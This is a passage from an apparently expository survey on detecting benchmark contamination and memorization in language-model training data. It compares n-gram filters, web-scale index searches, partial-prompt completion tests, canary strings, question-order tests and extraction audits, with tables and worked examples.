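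Later developers tried to identify stock text by other means. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of common 13-word runs, drawn from Wikipedia and the training data, that its filter is meant to ignore. Examples include answer choices such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". The *MixtureVitae* paper (2025), which presents an open training corpus, describes three filters. The first removes common words such as "the" and "of" before the text is cut into runs, so a match has to cover 13 of the remaining words. The second uses search patterns to discard boilerplate, exam instructions and formatting. The third drops any run from a benchmark's test questions that also occurs in its training questions, since the two sets share stock phrasing.

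Both filters can miss copied text. Removing common words may leave a short question with fewer than 13 words, so a program needs a separate rule to catch it. Subtracting the training questions removes the shared template, but it also removes any passage or question that appears in both the benchmark's training and test sets, so a copy of that text on the web no longer counts as a match.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a tool called decon that gives common runs less weight instead of ignoring them. It was built for the Olmo 3 models, the successors to OLMo 2. The tool finds a stretch of a training document that shares at least one run with a benchmark item, extends the stretch in both directions until too many runs fail to match, and computes

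overlap = (summed rarity of the item's runs that match) ÷ (summed rarity of all the item's runs)

Rarity is measured by inverse document frequency, which is higher for runs found in fewer documents. Suppose a question has ten runs. Eight are stock exam phrasing with a rarity of 1 each, and two are distinctive with a rarity of 6 each, for a total of 20. An unrelated exam that shares only the stock phrasing matches 80% of the runs, which is the usual threshold for contamination, but its overlap weighted by rarity is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

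The tool builds its index from the benchmarks, so a run apparently counts as rare when few benchmark items contain it, no matter how many web pages do. One advantage over the ten-document rule is that a question keeps its full weight after spreading to a thousand websites. But the Lincoln quotation would also keep its full weight if only one benchmark item used it.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) used a modified version of the tool to search its training data for items from 208 benchmarks and removed 197,149 matches. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for about 85% of them. Many are probably real copies of benchmark questions, given how widely people copy MMLU. But MMLU also contains many textbook statements and stock answer choices, and the count alone does not show how many matches came from those.

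### What a search of the web finds now

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a compressed index that can search 46 terabytes of text for any exact string. They searched several corpora for the test items of 24 benchmarks. For each item, they took the 50-character stretch starting at each word and calculated the share of these stretches that occur anywhere in the corpus. They classed an item as clean if the share was below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The table gives the share of dirty items. DCLM-baseline is a large filtered collection of web pages, and the last two columns cover raw web crawls from early 2025.

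| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 8.0% | 18.4% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

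Xu and colleagues' search marked only 2.8% of SQuAD's passages as dirty in the Pile, even though the passages come from Wikipedia, which is one of the Pile's sources. GPT-3's developers had flagged 94% of SQuAD2's items with a rule that required only one shared run of text. Part of the gap comes from Xu and colleagues' higher threshold, and part probably comes from edits to the articles and differences in formatting, since their search requires an exact match, including capitalization. The SQuAD rate also rose twelvefold from one 2025 crawl to the next, so a low rate in one crawl is weak evidence about the next.

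To find out what the dirty items had matched, Xu and colleagues took each item's rarest 50-character stretch, retrieved the text around it in the corpus, and had GPT-4o mini sort the matches into four types.

| What the matching text contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
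| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (a false positive) | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

On these figures, requiring an 80% match removes most of the false alarms that quotations and stock phrases cause. The remaining ones involve very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a benchmark of common-sense questions, matched a line in what looks like film dialogue. Even a real match may not be a copy of the benchmark, because some MMLU questions also appear on practice-question websites that did not take them from MMLU. The source makes little difference to a benchmark score, since the model has trained on the question and its answer either way, but it would matter to someone trying to show that the developer had used the MMLU files.

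### Whether the passage alone counts

Xu and colleagues searched for the questions of question-and-answer benchmarks such as MMLU, but for the passages of benchmarks that include them, such as SQuAD. A SQuAD item is therefore dirty if the corpus contains its Wikipedia paragraph, whether or not it contains the question. This means the 40.1% for SQuAD does not measure the same thing as the 27.7% for MMLU.

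Brown and colleagues took the opposite view. The model receives the passage as part of the test, they argued, so having trained on the passage but not on the questions is not meaningfully cheating. Ettinger and colleagues built the same view into their tool, which aims to distinguish text derived from a benchmark item from the source material that the item itself was derived from. The tool scores each item as a weighted sum of its overlaps, with standard weights of 0.7 for the question, 0.2 for the answer and 0.1 for the passage:

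score = 0.7 × question overlap + 0.2 × answer overlap + 0.1 × passage overlap

The tool also checks the question first, and it counts the passage only if a training document matches enough of the question.

The available scores favour this second view, though not decisively. If training on a passage helped, models should do better on the items that use it. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM-baseline, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on SQuAD and BoolQ, two benchmarks with passages, without the items that overlapped heavily with its training data. GPT-3 scored 1.4 points lower on SQuAD2 without the overlapping items. Neither comparison controls for how hard the items are.

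When a training set contains the questions as well, the effect can be larger. Ettinger and colleagues ran the middle stage of a model's training twice, once on cleaned data and once on the same data uncleaned. The model trained on cleaned data did substantially worse on DROP and SQuAD. Much of the removed DROP material, more than 60,000 items, consisted of the benchmark's own training questions, so the lower scores may reflect less practice with that kind of question as well as less memorization. On GSM8K, the model trained on cleaned data did better, even though the uncleaned data contained the entire benchmark. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test.

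A model that already knows the passage may answer a reading test from memory instead of finding the answer in the text. The same problem affects any question about a well-known fact, whichever page the model learned it from, so it is a reason to write reading tests about obscure subjects rather than evidence that the benchmark leaked. The passage does count as contamination when the test is to predict the passage itself, as in the Wikipedia benchmarks that Brown and colleagues dropped.

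It is also unclear how many of the dirty SQuAD items in DCLM-baseline had only their passages in the corpus. SQuAD and CoQA supplied 493 of the roughly 1,740 dirty items. GPT-4o mini sorted about 85% of the total, or about 1,470, into the two types that include both question and answer. The other benchmarks had only about 1,240 dirty items, so those two types must include at least 220 or so from SQuAD and CoQA. Copies of the SQuAD dataset on the web, with the questions printed next to the passages, would explain this. But SQuAD's answers are phrases taken from its passages, so GPT-4o mini may also have found the answer in the passage and counted the item as fully leaked.

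### One item under three rules

An invented reading-comprehension item shows how much the rule matters. Its passage stands in for a well-known encyclopedia paragraph: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Workers finished it in March 1889 for a world's fair. Many artists had signed a letter against it." The question is "In what year did workers finish the Eiffel Tower?" and the answer is 1889.

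The passage has 29 words, which give 17 runs of 13 words, and 153 characters, which give 21 stretches of 50 characters. The table covers four training pages, each treated as the only relevant page in its corpus. The last column uses the standard weights from Olmo 3.

| Training page | GPT-3's rule: any shared 13-word run | Infini-gram mini's rule: share of the passage | Olmo 3's rule: weighted score |
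|---|---|---|---|
| A mirror site with the passage only | Contaminated | 21 of 21, dirty | Stops at the question check |
| A travel blog that quotes the first two sentences | Contaminated | 12 of 21, suspicious | Stops at the question check |
| A quiz site with the question and answer only | Clean | 0 of 21, clean | 0.9 |
| A copy of the benchmark item | Contaminated | 21 of 21, dirty | 1.0 |

The first two rules flag the mirror site and miss the quiz site, although only the quiz site would let a model memorize the answer to this question. The quiz site's text is ten words long, so it cannot contain a 13-word run, and Infini-gram mini's rule does not search for the question. Olmo 3's rule correctly flags only the quiz site.

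The tool's score of 0.9 for the quiz site may be too high, however, because the tool reduces the weight of any question with fewer than 20 distinct runs of words and moves the difference to the other parts. If it cuts the text into runs of three words, this question has seven, and its weight falls from 0.7 to about 0.47. The quiz site's score would then be between 0.67, if all the freed weight went to the passage, which does not match, and 0.90, if it all went to the answer, which does. The tool then lowers the scores of short texts further. These corrections are meant to stop short stock phrases from triggering matches, but they also make short leaked questions easier to miss.

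Measuring how much of a training document appears in the test data, rather than the reverse, misses different cases. *Infini-gram* (2024), the index that supplied the copy counts for Nik Khah's sentences, removed a training document only if at least 80% of its 13-word runs occurred in the test data. This rule keeps a book that a benchmark quotes once, but it also keeps a long page of quiz questions that includes a few from the benchmark. In RedPajama, an open training corpus, the rule removed 0.08% of the documents, and 84% of those were files from GitHub, where programmers often copy code and licences whole.

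### Reworded questions and matching by meaning

These rules all depend on shared wording, so none reliably finds a paraphrased or translated question. For example, one ARC question asks for the best unit to express the distance from the Milky Way to other galaxies. If a quiz site asked "Which unit would an astronomer use for the gap between two galaxies?" and offered the same four choices, the two versions would have no 13-word sequence in common.

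Some developers therefore add a second search that compares meanings. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then measures how close two lists are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cybersecurity model, first searches for 8-word runs and then collects pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 as possible paraphrases.

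Searching by meaning takes much more computation than looking up strings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched three entire datasets used to fine-tune Olmo 3 this way, but only 1% of the pretraining data. A sample that small can show how common near-copies are, but it gives little evidence about any one question. A reworded question that appears on one page has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and one that appears on 50 pages has about a 40% chance.

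Matching by meaning also brings back the problem of famous subjects in a worse form. A page can resemble the Eiffel Tower passage without quoting it, by describing when and where the tower went up, as thousands of pages do. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) measured how often such a search goes wrong in data for reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a program checks the model's answers. The researchers reviewed a sample of the removed items and found that 88% should have stayed when the similarity threshold was 0.80. The figure fell to 20% at 0.95 but was 25% at 0.98.

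The study recommends reviewing the borderline pairs instead of searching for a better threshold. One policy that used such a review had no confirmed mistakes, but the sample contained only six of its removals, and the reviewers could not decide whether one of them was correct.

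## Testing a model for benchmark questions it has seen

In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024. None of the developers had disclosed their training data, so outsiders could not search it.

To test whether a model was trained on a benchmark, researchers can give it part of a question and see whether it completes the rest, or ask it for the marker that some benchmarks include in their files. If the model's probabilities are available, they can also compare its loss on the questions in their published order with its loss on the same questions shuffled.

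### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used partial prompts to investigate an odd result with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, even when the rewards were random, while Llama models did not. One explanation was that Qwen2.5 had already trained on the problems, and the random rewards only brought out memorized answers.

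The researchers cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, gave the model the first part as plain text, and had it continue with the most likely token at every step. One problem was to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the text only up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

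The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly school contest, and LiveMathBench is a set of problems released in May 2025.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% given | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% given | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% given | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
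| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

With 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The 2025 problems would be a weak control on their own, because they come from other sources and their wording may be harder to guess. But Llama received the same MATH-500 problems, so easy wording cannot explain a gap of 54.6% to 3.8%. General skill at guessing how mathematics problems end cannot explain it either, since Qwen would then have completed some of the 2025 problems too.

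Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, and random rewards gave no reliable improvement on these. This fits their explanation, but prior exposure is not the only difference between the two tests. The new problems are long arithmetic expressions rather than competition problems, and the researchers had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one.

The results with 80% of the text are harder to trust. Both models were released before the February 2025 AIME, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the exam's 30 problems exactly and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.

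### When little is left to guess

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often the test goes wrong in this way on seven small open models: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3 7B, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models. Anand used the same three cuts, counted in words, and scored the completions in two ways. An exact match requires the whole ending. ROUGE-L is more lenient. It measures the share of words that match in the same order, with gaps allowed, and Anand flagged a problem if it reached 0.75. To reach that score, a model must produce six words in order when seven are left, or 23 when 30 are left.

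The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems that ROUGE-L flagged after a 60% cut, by the number of words left.

| Model | 25 or more (55 problems) | 15 to 24 (105) | 9 to 14 (162) | 8 or fewer (178) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.5% | 16.2% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.0% | 2.9% | 8.0% | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 4.8% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
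| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 9.6% |

Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of the flags came from endings of at most eight words. These flags could still be correct, because a model that remembers a problem imperfectly is also more likely to get a short ending right than a long one. To find out how many flags were false, Anand needed problems the models could not have memorized.

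The controls were the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. The 2026 contest took place after all seven models were released. The 2025 contest took place too late to be in the training data of the Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill models, but it could have been in the training data of Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Similar versions of several 2025 problems were also online before the contest.

| Share of each problem given | False positives, ROUGE-L | False positives, exact match |
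|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 8.6% |

Exact match also produced no false positives at a 40% cut. On the 2026 problems alone, it flagged 6.2% of the completions at an 80% cut and wrongly flagged every model at least once. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and that request is often all that remains after an 80% cut.

The finding of no false positives at the 60% cut comes from 420 completions, by seven models on the same 60 problems. The completions are not independent, because an ending that one model can guess is often guessable for the others. A single model with no false positives in 60 problems could still have a true false-positive rate of about 5%. That rate would hardly affect Wu and colleagues' 54.6%, but it could account for all of the 2.2% of MATH-500 problems that Olmo 3 completed exactly at the same cut.

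At the 80% cut, Olmo 3 completed 11.0% of MATH-500 problems exactly and 11.7% of the AIME controls, which were mostly or entirely new to it. The MATH-500 figure alone therefore does not show contamination.

### Stock endings and predictable endings

Boilerplate is an obvious possible cause of these false positives. Anand counted 6,519 copies of the phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" in the OLMo 2 training corpus and 1,225 in the web collection DCLM-baseline. A model trained on thousands of such endings could add one to a new problem.

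To test this, Anand compared each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length. If a completion resembled one of those unrelated endings about as closely as it resembled the right one, the benchmark's shared phrasing could explain the flag. Before the main experiment, Anand predicted that this check would remove at least 30% of the flags. It removed only 21% of the 384 flags at a 60% cut. This was the only one of four advance predictions that failed.

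Anand argues that most of the other flags on short endings come from problems whose beginning determines their ending. Here is an invented example: "A train leaves at noon and travels 60 miles an hour. A second train leaves an hour later and travels 80 miles an hour. How many hours after noon does the second train catch up with the first?" Cutting the problem at 80% leaves the eight words after "does". Few writers would end the question differently, so a good model might produce all eight without having seen the problem. A filter for common phrases would not help, because the ending is predictable only from the rest of the problem.

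The flags for Olmo 3 also did not match the problems it had likely seen. Its pretraining data has no public index, so Anand used DCLM-baseline and the OLMo 2 corpus as stand-ins and searched them for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. At a 60% cut, ROUGE-L flagged Olmo 3 on 1 of the 28 problems whose words appeared in DCLM-baseline, and on 16 of the 163 whose words appeared in neither collection. Because the searches used stand-ins, they are weak evidence about any one problem. The matching runs also had a median of only three copies in the OLMo 2 corpus, and Wei and colleagues' insertion experiments found that too few to leave a clear trace in a model of this size.

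Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of each problem, scoring by exact match, and either reporting results by the number of words left or requiring at least 15. That minimum excludes many short questions. When the model is given 60% of each problem, 36% of MATH-500 problems have eight words or fewer left.

### Comparing a model with other families

Most false positives are caused by features of the individual problem, so other models' scores on the same problem are a useful baseline. In Anand's cross-family calibration, a flag is model-specific only if the tested model scores at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families is below 0.5.

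Five of the seven models belong to different families from Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.9 on a problem's ending and those five score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their median is 0.4, so the calibration keeps the flag. If the model that scored 0.4 had scored 0.7 instead, the median would be 0.6, and the calibration would drop the flag because most of the other models could finish the problem too.

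The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems flagged before and after calibration.

| Model | 40% given | 60% given | 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.0% → 9.8% | 22.6% → 11.4% | 35.8% → 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.4% → 3.6% | 14.6% → 5.8% | 24.6% → 6.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.8% → 0.2% | 9.8% → 1.6% | 19.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.6% → 0.8% | 9.4% → 1.4% | 21.8% → 1.6% |
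| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.4% → 0.4% | 8.0% → 1.6% | 18.2% → 1.8% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the uncalibrated rate nearly triples between the 40% and 80% cuts, while the calibrated rate hardly changes. Guessing gets easier as the ending gets shorter, so the calibrated signal is unlikely to come from guessing. Model size does not explain the remaining flags either, since more remain for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than for the larger Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. The study therefore supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2.5 had trained on MATH problems, but it also shows that many individual flags were unreliable.

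The calibration has the same weakness as a reference model in a loss test. If every family trained on a much-copied problem and can recite it, the median is high and the calibration removes a correct flag. Four of the five models in Qwen2.5-7B's comparison group are related to it. Two are fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math, and two are from Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3. The Qwen3 models in Anand's study kept model-specific flags on at most 1.6% of problems, perhaps because they are small. Any problems these relatives remembered would make the calibrated figure for Qwen2.5 too low.

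### A marker that became a quotation

BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks published in 2022, included a canary string, a unique sequence of hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f). BIG-bench asked anyone who posted or discussed the tasks to include the string, so that developers could remove those pages from their training data. Unlike a famous line or the end of a mathematics problem, the string cannot be guessed from knowledge of English, and a model has practically no chance of producing it by luck. A model without web access that outputs the string must therefore have trained on text containing it.

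But the string now appears outside BIG-bench, including in blog posts about AI evaluation. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that later benchmarks often extended the BIG-bench string to make their own markers, so that a developer who filtered for the original would drop their files too. According to the post, the string has turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more recently in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

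The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from Gemini 3 Pro's ability to output the canary string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That does not follow, because the model could have learned the string from a BIG-bench task file, a file from some other benchmark, or an essay that quotes the string and contains no test questions.

The essay is a realistic possibility because Google filters for the text of benchmark questions, not for canary strings. Even a perfect filter of this kind would keep every page that quotes the string without any questions. In the discussion under *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini calls this approach stronger than canary filtering, because it also catches questions on pages that lack the string. The post's author thinks it is weaker and worries about benchmarks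 that Google did not think to exclude.

Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because Anthropic says in the report published with the model that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench marker. Anthropic also says that formatting differences let some benchmark documents past its filters, and perhaps the marker got through the same way.

A model that cannot produce a benchmark's marker string may still have trained on the benchmark. If someone copies the test questions onto a quiz site without the string, a developer who drops every page containing the string would still train on that site.

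Stronger evidence connects the model to the questions themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's contamination check found that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of the reported results. Outsiders cannot run that check, but they could test whether a model completes long passages from the task files that are rarely quoted elsewhere.

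Anthropic's report shows how to use a model's behaviour and a search together. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted an AIME problem about the divisors of 2025 that asks for the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator. It reached an incorrect probability, 27,903/32,768. The two numbers add up to 60,671, but the model gave their sum as 237, which is the official answer. Anthropic says this suggests memorization.

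The model may have worked out the answer without writing the steps down. One line earlier, it had written the correct numerator, 27,904, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, whose numerator and denominator add up to 237. Anthropic found better evidence by searching its training data, which contained reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models.

Anthropic suggests attaching canary strings to published model answers as well as to benchmarks. This would help developers remove pages with those answers from training data. But the strings would also appear on more pages that contain no benchmark files, so a model's ability to recite them would be weaker evidence that it had seen the benchmark.

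### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does not depend on how predictable each question is. It requires the model's probabilities but not its training data. Benchmark authors usually publish their questions in one file, and for most benchmarks the order is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model that has trained on the file several times may have learned which question follows which, and may therefore assign the published order a higher probability.

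The tester joins all the questions into one text, computes its log-probability, shuffles the questions, and repeats the computation many times. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the file, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

The 99 shuffles and the published order make 100 orders. If the published order is no different to the model from a random shuffle, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. If no shuffle is more probable than the published order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four are, p = 0.05, and if 49 are, p = 0.50. With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot go below 0.01, however well the model has memorized the file.

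A question's fame cannot produce a low p-value. Suppose one item quotes the Gettysburg Address and has a total loss of 15 nats, where an ordinary item of its length would have 90. This lowers all 100 totals by the same 75 nats, so it does not change the rank of the published order. The same holds for stock phrasing, and for a question that a thousand websites have copied without the rest of the benchmark.

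A famous sequence of items can cause a false alarm, though. If a benchmark's items were the verses of a psalm in their usual order, any model trained on the psalm would assign that order a high probability, even if it had never seen the benchmark. A model would also assign a high probability to the original order of a file that numbers its questions or groups them by subject, even if it had never seen the questions. The false-positive guarantee holds only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the authors made the file. Fu and colleagues doubt that coding and reasoning benchmarks meet this condition.

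Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into 50 groups of neighbouring questions to get smaller p-values with less computation. Within each group, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders. They then use a standard test to check whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero.

The test was tried on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted a chosen number of times. It did not detect any of the three sets inserted once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Every set inserted ten or more times had a p-value below one in a billion. In a further experiment with up to seven copies, the test began to detect sets reliably at about four copies.

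The four copies were in a corpus of only 20 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 corpus is about 200 times larger, so the same rate there would be about 800 copies. This comparison is rough, and larger models need fewer copies. Still, Oren and colleagues assume that corpus size does not matter when they infer from high p-values that several public models are unlikely to have seen most test sets more than 2 to 10 times.

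The lowest p-value among those results on public models was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Oren and colleagues regard it as borderline because they ran dozens of tests.

The test can give false positives when the order of questions in a file is not arbitrary, as happened with MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Researchers used two models as controls that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical papers. The test still flagged at least one of them on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. After the researchers excluded those files, the other 43 together gave p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They treat these results as only a hint of mild contamination, because excluding files breaks the test's statistical guarantee.

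*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the order test at a strict threshold of 0.001 and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma 7B, Google's open model. One of the datasets behind these flags was XQUAD, a translated reading test with several questions on each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, the published order would be easier for any model to predict. But the test should then have flagged the base version of Gemma too, so file order alone doesn't fully explain the results.

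The test is unaffected by how famous the questions are, but this also limits what it can find. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that the test detects the dataset as a file, so it misses questions that are paraphrased, laid out differently, or encountered one at a time. A model could train on every MMLU question from practice websites, in a different order, and memorize all the answers without the test detecting it.

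### Exposure that leaves no recitation

Partial prompts can also miss exposure after a model has been fine-tuned. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly in Wu and colleagues' test. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed 2.6% in Anand's test with prompts cut at the same point, hardly more than Olmo 3. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would find no sign that the original had memorized much of the benchmark.

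Anand suggests that the memorized problems may still help the fine-tuned model's score, but did not test this. The extra training may have erased the memory, or it may have changed only how the model responds to half a question, since a model trained to answer questions may start solving the problem instead of completing its wording. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B shows a smaller drop of the same kind. The base model gave exact completions 21.2% of the time in Wu and colleagues' test, and the chat version did so 8.8% of the time in Anand's. Later training can weaken the signals that contamination tests look for without removing the contamination's effect on scores, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

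Paraphrased questions can escape all three tests. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, entered the model's training data. GPQA is distributed as a single set of files labeled "train" by default, so a program that selected data by label included it. The model saw the questions as paraphrases mixed into a large amount of other text. The developers tracked its benchmark scores during training, but the scores rose slowly and looked like real progress. They learned of the mistake when outsiders inspected the public training data.

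## Verbatim reproduction as evidence of memorization

An extraction audit gives a model part of a text and checks whether it writes the rest. Auditors use this method on benchmark questions, novels, news articles and personal records. A long exact match looks like better evidence of memorization than a low loss, since a model is unlikely to write a page of a novel by luck. But the prompt may have revealed the words, or the text may follow a pattern that any good model can continue. Even if the model did memorize the words, it may have learned them from a copy other than the one being tested.

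### Prefix in, continuation out

The auditor splits a passage into a prompt and a target. Usually the first 50 tokens (the prefix) are the prompt and the next 50 are the target. The auditor gives the model only the prefix and compares its continuation with the target.

The simplest score is whether the model reproduces the target exactly under greedy decoding, in which it picks its most likely token at every step. This score is coarse, because a model that ranks a single correct token second will write a different one there and usually drift away from the text.

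A finer score is the probability that the model would write the whole target if it drew each token at random according to its own probabilities:

probability of the target = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

An auditor can calculate the exact probability of the target, however small, without waiting for the model to produce it, by feeding the model the real text and multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens. A 50-token target has a probability of about 0.5% if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 10⁻¹⁵ if every token has 0.5. The loss is another form of this probability, so an average loss of 1 nat over 50 tokens is a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². An audit scored this way is therefore a loss test on text with a prefix, and it has the same problem with predictable text.

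The length of the match also matters. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. A much shorter match may just be a common phrase.

### Prompts that give the answer away

Cooper and colleagues put 50-token Wikipedia passages in prompts and asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, to repeat them. It correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones. An auditor who had tested only the first group could have reported that the model reproduces 70% of its training data. Real audits can reveal the answer in the prompt in less obvious ways.

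*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The researchers cut each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and gave the model a plot summary of each excerpt, about half its length. The model wrote each passage 100 times, and the researchers counted as memorized every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book.

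Cooper considers the measurement invalid. Five words are far too few to show memorization, and the summary supplies the characters, the events and some of the phrasing. The researchers discarded five-word runs that also occurred in the prompt, but a model can still produce a match by reordering words from the summary. The number of attempts also makes chance matches likely. A phrase with a 1% chance of appearing in one output has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100. Because the researchers ran no control on books the models had never seen, it is unknown how much of the 85–90% is memory. The researchers also report unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

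The prompt search that "succeeded" on both Wayne Gretzky's line and Jalen Brunson's 2026 remark has a similar weakness. A sentence passes if the search finds a prompt, usually gibberish, that is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17-token line, a sentence-to-prompt ratio of 1.21, and a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05.

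The Gretzky result is stronger than the Brunson result, because the Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", while the Gretzky prompt contained none of the words in its target. Adding a penalty of one token for each reused word would push Brunson's ratio below 1 and leave Gretzky's unchanged. Cooper and colleagues also had to loosen the success rule, because in 11 of their 16 runs the original software accepted prompts that did not produce the sentence. One quotation shows that the method can pass unseen text, but not how often it does. The method's inventors had tested it on random strings and recent news sentences, but neither resembles a famous quotation, and those tests used different models from the ones behind their main results.

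### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Models reproduce text for different reasons, even when the prompt is clean and the match is long. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) categorizes the 32-token continuations that the Pythia models can reproduce exactly from a 32-token prompt.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* classes a memorized sequence as recitation when it has at least six duplicates in the corpus. Recited text is largely web-page boilerplate, liturgy and software licences. Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat themselves or count upwards, such as a numbered list of chapters, which a model can continue correctly without having seen them. Recollection covers the rest, which is rare text that neither repeats itself nor counts upwards.

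They chose the cut-off of six because the perplexity of memorized and unmemorized sequences differed most at that point. Among heavily duplicated sequences, the two groups had almost the same perplexity, so low perplexity no longer predicted which ones a model would recite.

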